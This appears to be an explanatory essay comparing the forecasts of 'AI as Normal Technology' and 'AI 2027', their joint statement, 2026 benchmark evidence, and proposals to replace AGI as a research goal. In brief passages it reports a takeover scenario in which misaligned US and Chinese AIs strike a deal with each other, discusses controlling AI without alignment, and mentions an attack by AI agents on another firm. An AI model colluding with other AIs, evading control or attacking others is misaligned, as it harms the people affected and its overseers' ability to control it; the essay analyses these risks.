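"AI as Normal Technology" bases its prediction of slow change on four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and the technology diffuses through the economy as organisations and laws change to make use of it. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model as an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it as an innovation, and law firms taking up the tool in large numbers as diffusion.

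Narayanan's slides give a measure and some speed limits for each stage:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Products are less reliable than models are capable |
| Early adoption | Individuals build simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
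| Wider diffusion | Products adapt to each person | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Invention can be slower than the number of papers suggests. For decades, researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this study in a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes.

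A good test score also doesn't guarantee a good product. AI can pass the bar exam, but practicing law involves different work from answering exam questions. A product has to be reliable too. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper in which Narayanan, Kapoor and others propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability lags behind. Developing a reliable product can take a long time. AlphaZero, a chess program, learned in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by collecting data as they drove, but the process took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers could expand their trials only gradually.

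People adopt tools slowly even when they have easy access to them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply a gain of about 25% in the hours when people use AI. Even if better models doubled that gain, productivity would rise by at most 1.75 points until people used AI for more of their work.

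Safety concerns slow adoption further in fields such as medicine. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

The last stage is often the slowest. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged the production line around many small motors. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, partly because the sectors that used it were at first a small part of the economy. Some institutions resist even obvious improvements. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost.

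They also find that AI often speeds up steps that weren't the main cause of delay. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, one for design and nine for trials and approval. An AI that designed it instantly would shorten the wait by only 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it. If they are right, people will still have many chances to intervene after a laboratory has finished its work. The Collingridge dilemma would then be milder than it looks, and a hospital's rules for using AI might matter more than the research goals of the company that built it. But this assumes that nothing irreversible happens inside the laboratory, and *AI 2027* argues that something irreversible could happen there.

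### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust anyone's P(doom) enough to base policy on it. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds of a hand, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore want governments to reduce the uncertainty through research and to prepare for surprises. They call this preparation resilience and define it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm" (quoted in Austin ML Journal Club, *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025).

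Restricting a model so that it refuses to write persuasive emails, for fear that criminals will use them to steal passwords or money (phishing), would frustrate honest users, and criminals could get around the restriction by making their request sound harmless. Resilience measures such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect people no matter who wrote the message. Narayanan would also protect the free press and fair labour markets, because he thinks strong democratic institutions are the best defence against catastrophe.

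The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, calls this approach brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Once someone gets past it, society may have few other defences. They also think nonproliferation concentrates power in governments and large companies. But resilience often takes dull, difficult work across many institutions, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry that governments will neglect it until they have to take more onerous and less effective measures.

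The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI widely makes emergencies easier to manage. If a government wanted to tighten sanctions on a terrorist group quickly, it would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This is a fair objection to treating decentralisation as a defence in itself, but not to email filters or better hospitals. A deeper problem, which Altman's trust in a resilient society also faces, is that nobody could repair the damage after a fatal mistake.

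### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, whose authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Scott Alexander, describes a scenario in which AI companies use their own systems to speed up AI research. Each generation helps to build the next, and progress accelerates dramatically once AI can do all the research. This leads to "Agent-5", a system far more intelligent than people by almost any measure. Politicians and armed forces also come to rely on AI. In the worst branch, the United States and China try to use misaligned AIs to defend themselves against each other, and the two AIs make a deal with each other. People can still influence the outcome for a short time, and even a mediocre system of control can give humanity enough time to muddle through.

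Full automation matters so much because even a small share of work left to people limits how fast research can go. If AI did 70% of research work instantly and people did the remaining 30% at their old speed, research would go 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast. If AI did 95%, research would go 20 times as fast. If it did everything, people would no longer limit the pace. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for the feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI.

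Narayanan and Kapoor don't think recursive self-improvement would produce superintelligence, because some of the limits on AI are outside the laboratory. An AI can't replace years of experience with real users, or the cooperation of regulators, by improving its own design. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. *Lab vs. Life*, an independent analysis of the essay by Second Thoughts, has a subtitle that sums up the issue well: what if nobody can develop AGI "in an ivory tower"?

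### The six disputed theses

The AI Futures Project first disputes the thesis that advanced AI will spread slowly. It argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, and that "AI as Normal Technology" covers only the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures often mix trivial uses with serious ones. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but the uses counted included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

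The gap between 76% and 12% is so wide that the surveys must have measured different things, and neither shows that medicine has reorganised around AI. But the scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, so it doesn't need hospitals to adopt AI quickly. AI companies already use their latest models with few legal restrictions.

The dispute over speed limits is about how much experience an AI needs in order to learn. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the AI Futures Project thinks self-driving cars took two decades because their learning was inefficient, which could improve. This weakens the driving example, though teenagers also have years of experience moving around in the world. It does less to weaken the essay's point that experiments on people are slow, which is similar to Pinker's.

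Narayanan and Kapoor doubt superintelligence partly because they think people are already near the limit of performance in many important tasks. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chance makes some error unavoidable in such tasks, whereas in chess a computer can win by calculating more. The AI Futures Project agrees that there is a limit but sees no reason to place it at the level of today's best people. Forecasters have kept improving since the 1980s, first when researchers identified unusually good individuals and later when websites began combining their predictions.

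Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability was never fixed by biology, because it includes mastery of tools such as AI. This is a good reply to anyone who compares AI with a person who has no computer, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If people may use ever better AI, the human team might win only because its AI was good. The original prediction allowed "simple automated tools", so a fair contest would have to limit people to those.

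Narayanan and Kapoor think people can limit what AI systems do without first making sure that the systems share human goals. The AI Futures Project accepts this for early systems, but it compares a superintelligence to Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, because a strong password stops an ordinary thief but not a determined intelligence agency. The comparison is reasonable if AI becomes that capable, so this disagreement largely repeats the one about superintelligence.

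The dispute over "speculative" risk is more independent. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. They also consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, but not nuclear war, because we can't find out by observation whether a war will happen.

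The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. It also points out that in early 2020 some people dismissed the possibility of a COVID pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. Uncertainty about a danger does seem to be no reason to ignore it, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite recommend that, since they want research to find out whether the assumptions hold.

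The last disagreement is about risks that may be decades away. Narayanan and Kapoor compare their position with that of people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. The AI Futures Project answers that people now wish earlier generations had done more about government debt and antibiotic resistance. When its members pressed them to describe 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such scenarios make sense only within the AI Futures Project's worldview. This reply is consistent with their position, but it gives governments little help in deciding how much to spend on distant risks.

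The AI Futures Project called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", because the two groups already agreed on transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

### The joint statement

In July 2025 Kapoor, Larsen and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. They looked for strongly held differences about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft of the joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, and Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised it until they were satisfied.

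The joint statement contains eleven agreements, the first two of which depend on the meaning of "strong AGI". The term refers to AI systems that can learn, adapt to new situations, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. This definition is far more demanding than the one in the Cybernews survey, in which over a fifth of researchers thought AGI already existed. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it wouldn't be one if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

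They also agree on several forecasts:

- AI may match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- AI may still fail at ordinary tasks in 2029, such as reliably booking a flight to Paris on a standard website.
- Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and the world in early 2029 will look much as it did in 2025.
- AI will be at least as important as the internet.

The agreement on dates was limited. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. These were two to four years later than their medians when they published *AI 2027*, so even they considered 2027 plausible but early.

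The other agreements concern policy. Both sides think alignment is unsolved, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow the industry. They generally welcome the spread of useful AI through the economy. They agree that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, but disagree about how rapid it could be. Much of this resembles the kind of agreement Stix and Maas describe, in which people support the same measures for different reasons.

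The two sides still disagree on three points. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need long interaction with the real world, while *AI 2027* argues that laboratories could get there by automating their own research. Both sides see a gap between benchmark scores and useful work, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much larger and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* also treats alignment as essential for strong AGI, because it predicts that other forms of control will fail as AI becomes more superhuman.

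### The evidence from 2026

The forecast about benchmarks did well, even for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve but AI at first could not. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score at its release in March 2026 was 0.5%. By 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. This doesn't favour either side, since both had said such a result was possible.

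Other results support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about what benchmarks measure. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Serious Insights' *State of AI 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that AI agents' success rate on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from 12% to about 66% in two years. The agents still failed about one attempt in three.

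METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the time a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, though METR later corrected its method and lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

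This is very fast progress, and it casts some doubt on the joint statement's expectation that AI before strong AGI won't work autonomously for long periods. But a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and a system that can complete long tasks may be reliable only on much shorter ones. If a system with a 16-hour horizon were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. This is a rough guide, because real failures don't follow such a neat pattern.

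Firms have adopted AI more gradually. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed US Census Bureau figures in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The share would reach 80% in almost ten years if it kept rising by the same number of points, or in a little over four if it kept rising by the same proportion. The AI Index figure that Serious Insights cites is much higher, 88% of organisations, probably because the surveys cover different kinds of organisation and count use differently. But the same index found that in nearly all business functions, the share deploying AI agents was still below 10%.

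These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion well, but they are only weak evidence against *AI 2027*. A few companies could automate AI research while most restaurants and builders carried on without AI. Evidence about AI research itself would distinguish the views better. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 essay on two case studies in which AI agents attempted open-ended AI research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the original questions rejected both results. Two cases can't settle the matter, and newer models may do better.

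Other evidence from 2026 counts against Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against a person's interests, so this doesn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, but it makes AI persuasion look less likely to be limited to human level. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that controlling AI without alignment didn't seem particularly hard. They revised this view in a September essay, mainly about control, after the incidents of summer 2026, which included an attack by OpenAI's agents on another firm.

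Both sides expected that AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast looks doubtful, because Williams's list of advances from 2026 already includes an apparent solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematics doesn't require laboratory experiments, and people may have chosen the problem and guided the work, but the result still came more than two years before the forecast's date.

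### Whether there is a middle between them

Many people have looked for a position halfway between *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is surprisingly hard, because the two views rest on different accounts of how technology changes society. *AI as Normal Technology* holds that the outside world limits what AI can do, however good its design becomes, while *AI 2027* holds that sufficiently capable AI overcomes most of those limits. Someone who combines the fast timeline of *AI 2027* with the reassuring account of control in *AI as Normal Technology* may therefore hold contradictory beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if their view is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole. They also suggest that it may be the middle ground people want, since they compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects.

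They are right that averaging the two forecasts is a mistake. If *AI 2027* puts a transformation five years away and *AI as Normal Technology* puts it 50 years away, a person who finds them equally plausible shouldn't plan confidently for year 27 or 28. She should prepare for both dates and prefer measures that are useful in either case.

But the word "worldview" makes these positions sound more unified than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. Someone could therefore expect firms to adopt AI over decades and still fear what a laboratory might build in the meantime. *AI 2027* also allows for a long transition, in which AI becomes as good as top humans at many jobs well before it can do nearly all of them. In that case, *AI 2027* suggests, AI might stop being a normal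 technology somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider common ground on policy more important than shared beliefs. They expect even the relatively easy measures that both sides support to be very hard to carry out. If governments can't manage those, Narayanan and Kapoor see little hope for the far more radical measures sought by people worried about imminent superintelligence.

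## The proposal to drop artificial general intelligence as the goal of research

The two sides of the joint statement could agree about "strong AGI" only after they had written their own definition of it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that a better definition wouldn't be enough. They want researchers to replace AGI as their guiding goal with many specific scientific, engineering and social goals.

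Unlike the campaign to prohibit superintelligence, this proposal wouldn't forbid anyone to build anything. It would change what researchers count as success.

### Six traps

The paper describes six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

An *illusion of consensus* occurs when people use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that work largely on their own and do most economically valuable work better than people. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A workforce of robots that had learned most trades at enormous expense but could learn nothing new would meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's.

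Vague goals also *supercharge bad science*, because almost any result can pass for progress towards them. One research team attributed "imagination" to a model that linked objects in a picture to their wider context, but that claim needs evidence about what human imagination is. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) similarly criticises claims about supposed "sparks" of AGI. Much simpler models, like language models, contain patterns that correlate with facts about the world.

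Researchers *presume value-neutrality* when they treat a goal as purely technical even though it depends on a judgement about what matters. The paper's example is "universal intelligence", which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula covers every environment that a computer could simulate and halves an environment's weight with each extra bit needed to describe it. Nursing a confused patient takes so many bits to describe that it would add almost nothing to an agent's score. This weighting is a choice about which abilities are worth having, though it may suit a theorist.

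In a *goal lottery*, goals win because of luck or incentives. For example, researchers who set a record on a popular benchmark get publicity and money, even if the test questions leaked into the training data and the score poorly predicts how well the system will work for users.

*Generality debt* is named after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that cause more work later. A developer who promises a system that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for. But engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, and a system meant for everything has no typical conditions to test under. The staff of a maternity ward, for example, will probably have to find out for themselves whether it works there.

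*Normalized exclusion* means that the people and disciplines a technology affects have little say in its goals. The paper cites reports from December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The two companies set this financial threshold by themselves, although AGI is supposed to change everyone's life.

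The list is more convincing as a description of AI research than as a case against AGI in particular. For example, leaked test questions would make a cancer benchmark unreliable too. The best evidence on researchers' stated goals also comes largely from a period when few mentioned AGI.

### What researchers said they valued

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied 100 of the most highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS, another leading conference. They took papers from 2018 and 2019 and from ten years earlier so that a passing fashion wouldn't distort the results. They read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions sentence by sentence, over 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every property presented as desirable. They began with a list of ethical principles from earlier work and added other values as they found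 them.

They also graded how far each paper connected its work to a need in society, and whether it discussed possible harm:

| How the paper treats a social need | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Doesn't mention one | 68% |
| Mentions one without explaining the connection | 17% |
| Explains the connection to some extent | 11% |
| Explains it rigorously | 4% |

Of the 100 papers, one discussed negative effects, another mentioned that there might be some, and 98 did not mention them. Nearly all (96%) praised performance, and 89% praised generalization, the ability to do well on new data. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. The share with ties to companies, through authors or funding, nearly doubled over the decade to 79%.

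Other readers might have graded some papers differently. Two people independently annotated 40% of the sample, and their agreement was substantial on social need and harm but only moderate on which values a paper expressed. The percentages also describe highly cited papers, which may differ from the average paper. Failing to discuss social need or harm isn't always a fault, least of all in pure theory.

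The study supports the claim that research goals express values even when nobody states them. In its sample, 96 papers praised performance and none praised justice, which shows the field's priorities. But the study counts slightly against the idea that AGI is to blame. In 2008 very few researchers described AGI as their aim, and most of the papers in the sample still didn't say whom the work would help. If researchers dropped AGI as a goal, many would probably go back to pursuing accuracy for its own sake.

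These figures, including the 68%, are too old to quote as facts about AI research in 2026, and newer studies don't replace them. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) used word lists to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Seven of the ten became more common in AI subfields, though computer vision, for example, still stood out for performance, generalizability and novelty. Jiang and colleagues don't report what share of abstracts mentioned a social need. *Research Borderlands* (2025) applied a similar method to more than 81,000 introductions, which are a better source than abstracts because authors usually explain there why they did the work. Automatic methods can cover far more papers than six people can read, but Birhane and colleagues tried some and found that they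 tended to pick up obvious values and miss subtler ones.

### Specific goals, many goals, more people

The paper first recommends that researchers state their goals in highly specific language. Otherwise developers can pursue one aim while the public believes they have achieved another. The paper also recommends pluralism, meaning many goals and several routes to each. This could mean spreading computing power across different approaches instead of putting most of it into AGI. The long neglect of neural networks is a good argument for pluralism, because a field that had backed only the then-popular methods would have missed the one that worked.

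The last recommendation is to let more people help set the goals, including users, experts from other fields, the workers who label data, and people the results will affect. This may make it harder to agree on specific goals. Pluralism eases the problem, since groups that disagree can pursue different goals, but someone still has to divide the computing budget among them.

If the field wants one overarching aim, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". On its own, this is about as vague as the "beneficial intelligence" of the Asilomar principles, and it seems to break their own rule about specific language. They respond that researchers already have sound methods for checking whether a product meets the needs of patients or consumers, but no such method for AGI. They want democratic procedures to settle disagreements about what counts as a benefit.

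### Rewriting "build AGI" as a specific goal

To judge the recommendations, suppose a university laboratory gives up the goal of building AGI and decides to help tenants who face eviction and can't afford a lawyer. Many such tenants lose their cases because they never send the court a valid reply. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | "Build AGI" | Rewritten goal |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | Everyone, supposedly | Tenants who face eviction without a lawyer |
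| Measure | Disputed | Share who file a valid reply on time, to rise from 40% to 50% |
| Limit | None stated | Serious legal errors in at most 1% of drafts; no data to landlords |
| Stopping condition | None stated | More than 10 serious errors in the first 1,000 drafts, or a gain below 5 points |

The laboratory could compare 1,000 tenants who get the system's help with 1,000 who don't. With groups of that size, chance would rarely shift the difference by more than about 4 points, so a real gain of 10 would stand out. During the trial, lawyers would check every draft before it went to court, so they could count the errors without any harming a tenant.

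The stopping rule works fairly well for systems with error rates well above or below the 1% limit. A system that makes a serious error in 0.5% of drafts has only about a 1% chance of making more than 10 in 1,000 drafts, so the laboratory would rarely abandon a good system. A system with a 2% error rate has about a 1% chance of passing. A system at the 1% limit would fail about 42% of the time, which seems acceptable when people's homes are at stake.

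The goal has weaknesses. A valid reply doesn't guarantee that a tenant keeps the home, and developers could raise the share by encouraging people to contest hopeless cases. Tenants' groups would probably notice these problems sooner than computer scientists, which is a practical reason for wider participation.

The rewritten goal also leaves the method open. The laboratory might adapt a large general model, train a small one, or find that a clearer paper form is enough, an option that a laboratory pursuing AGI would have no reason to try.

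### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

A public dispute in September 2026 showed what can happen when AGI is the goal. Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that determines what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

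The harness mattered more than reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness then discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out each game afresh. When OpenAI turned on the two memory settings it uses in its own products, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public puzzles. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings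 that any customer can use, provided that companies report them and the cost, but ruled out software written specially for the benchmark.

Both scores are legitimate: ARC Prize compares models under identical conditions, which it believes a future AGI should cope with, while OpenAI measures how its model performs as customers would use it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many reports, including TNW's own, mixed the two by setting Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, still an enormous improvement.

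With a specific goal, people would know which set-up to use. The tenants' laboratory should test the system with the memory and tools the tenants will have, and it could ignore the other score. If the goal is AGI, the right set-up depends on the definition of AGI, which people disagree about.

The larger claim, about AGI, had the same ambiguity. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at the launch OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. OpenAI's most striking evidence was the puzzle results, but the puzzles test something close to ARC Prize's definition of AGI, while OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of paid work. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement gave no result for Astra on GDPval, a test based on tasks from 44 occupations. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis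 ran its own version, Astra did worse than its predecessor, according to Live Science. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) had argued a few months earlier that AGI is better treated as a contested area of research than as a milestone for a "winning" vendor to declare.

All this fits the traps well, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had already doubted in 2025 whether the ARC benchmarks did more good than harm, because media attention encourages companies to chase the top score. But the episode also counts against them in one respect, because people whose stated purpose is to measure the distance to AGI did good science. ARC Prize published both scores, with costs, on the day of the launch. It had said in advance that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it said so again. It also reported that it had been wrong to expect that even an AI that solved the games would need many more moves than people do.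 In the Provider Adapter, Astra beat the human median on 96% of levels. Publishing the results let people who disagree about much else work from the same data. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model looked like a genuine advance but that success on the puzzles was no proof of AGI.

### The case for a general goal

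Supporters of AGI as a goal can point out that shared targets get results. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the ARC Prize Foundation's annual contest, records that paper submissions nearly doubled to 90 and that four leading companies now publish their scores on the foundation's puzzles. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose sharply within about six months of its release. Organising that much effort around many unrelated goals would be hard.

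The contest is weaker evidence than it looks, because money and better chips also drove that progress. The researchers shared a set of puzzles with a scoring rule, which is far more specific than "AGI", so the contest may show only that people work hard when they have a clear measure.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) draw roughly that lesson. The group, which includes Yann LeCun, also wants to abandon AGI as a goal, but would replace it with another shared goal, AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and also do useful things they can't. They argue that people only seem general because they don't notice what they are bad at. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, plays weakly compared with an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind,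 and Elon Musk have replied that a human brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people don't have enough of any of the three.

The proposal calls for a research goal that is feasible, consistent and measurable, and it would measure how quickly a system learns new tasks. As a capability target, this is a clear improvement on most definitions of AGI. But it leaves the ethical question open, because the goal depends on what is "important" and the proposal doesn't specify who decides that. A system that learned mass surveillance in a day would score as well as one that learned to triage patients just as quickly.

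The strongest argument for generality is that general models already produce specific benefits that nobody planned separately. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also plays video games, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. A legal software firm praised Astra for spotting unsupported assumptions in documents. That is close to what the tenants need, though the praise appeared in OpenAI's own announcement, without an error rate.

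General models may also be cheaper overall. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a separate system for each goal costs $5 million, while a general model costs $2 billion to train and $500,000 to adapt and test for each goal. For 100 goals, separate systems are cheaper, at $500 million against $2.05 billion. Beyond about 444 goals the general model is cheaper, and for 1,000 it costs half as much. Someone can therefore accept the paper's call for many goals and still want one very capable model to serve them. The remaining disagreement is whether generality should be the aim or a means, and the paper seems right that it should not be the aim. A laboratory with a specific goal, such as helping tenants, can still use a general model if it finds that to be the cheapest way.

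### The paper's rebuttal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues end by answering another objection, that researchers should keep AGI as the goal but define it better. They praise a proposal by Morris and colleagues to grade AI in levels, as engineers grade self-driving cars, and say they can't rule out that such work will succeed. But they still prefer to drop AGI as the goal, for three reasons.

One argument for dropping AGI as the goal is that people usually embrace it because they want a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. This argument will persuade only readers who already accept the recommendations.

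They also argue that even a careful definition cannot undo what the term AGI has come to mean to the public. "Intelligence" and "generality" sound useful for everything, so interested parties can attach utopian hopes or dystopian fears to AGI and ask for more power or money. The Astra launch supports their argument. ARC Prize had a definition and repeated its warning, but much of the press still led with the 99.9% figure and the "AGI era".

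Their remaining reason is that people who pursue AGI often lose sight of the needs technology should serve. That is plausible, and the older papers that Birhane and colleagues read suggest it also happens when researchers aren't pursuing AGI.

The rebuttal doesn't address the argument from unplanned benefits, and it leaves a practical problem for anyone who uses a general model for a specific goal. The tenants' laboratory can limit the errors in its letters and keep data from landlords, but it can't limit what the underlying model does elsewhere. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking. Only the company that trains the model can limit what it does across all its uses, and it has to set those limits before it knows what most of its customers will want.

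## The economists' proposal to direct AI towards supporting workers

OpenAI defines AGI as AI that would do most paid work better than people. Several economists think this is a poor goal for a society in which most people live on their wages. They argue that AI could instead make workers' skills more valuable, and that the outcome depends partly on what researchers and companies try to build.

In "The Wrong Kind of AI?", Daron Acemoglu, who later signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and Pascual Restrepo argued for directing AI towards supporting workers. They described AI as a platform that people can use either to automate existing tasks or to create new ones for workers. They thought innovation had leaned too far towards automation, and that this had held back wages and widened inequality. On this view, the direction of research is a social choice, because taxes, public funding and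 researchers' ambitions all affect it. The idea resembles differential technological development, but it sorts technologies by their effects on workers instead of by their danger.

### The task model

Early models of economic growth assumed that technology helps everyone in the same proportion. The task model drops this assumption. It divides production into tasks, each of which either people or machines carry out, and a new technology can then affect wages in three ways:

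1. A machine takes over a task, and the people who did it have to compete for other work. This lowers wages.
2. The machine does the task more cheaply, so output grows. This raises demand for the tasks that people still do.
3. The technology creates new tasks for people, which also raises demand for their work.

Suppose a small economy has ten tasks and spends the same amount on each. Ten workers do six of the tasks, machines do the other four, and output is worth $1,000. The workers receive six tenths of it, or $60 each. Now suppose two inventions would each raise output by 10%. One automates a task, and the other adds an eleventh task for workers.

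| | Output | Tasks done by workers | Wage | Income of machine owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1,000 | 6 of 10 | $60 | $400 |
| One task automated | $1,100 | 5 of 10 | $55 | $550 |
| One new task for workers | $1,100 | 7 of 11 | $70 | $400 |
| Both | $1,210 | 6 of 11 | $66 | $550 |

The two inventions have the same effect on output, but one cuts wages by $5 and the other raises them by $10. Automation would raise wages if it increased output by more than 20%, because the workers' half would then exceed the $600 they started with. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry most about what they call "so-so technologies", which are barely better than the people they replace.

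The new task helps workers only because workers do it. If a machine did the eleventh task, the workers would receive six elevenths of $1,100, or $60 each, as before.

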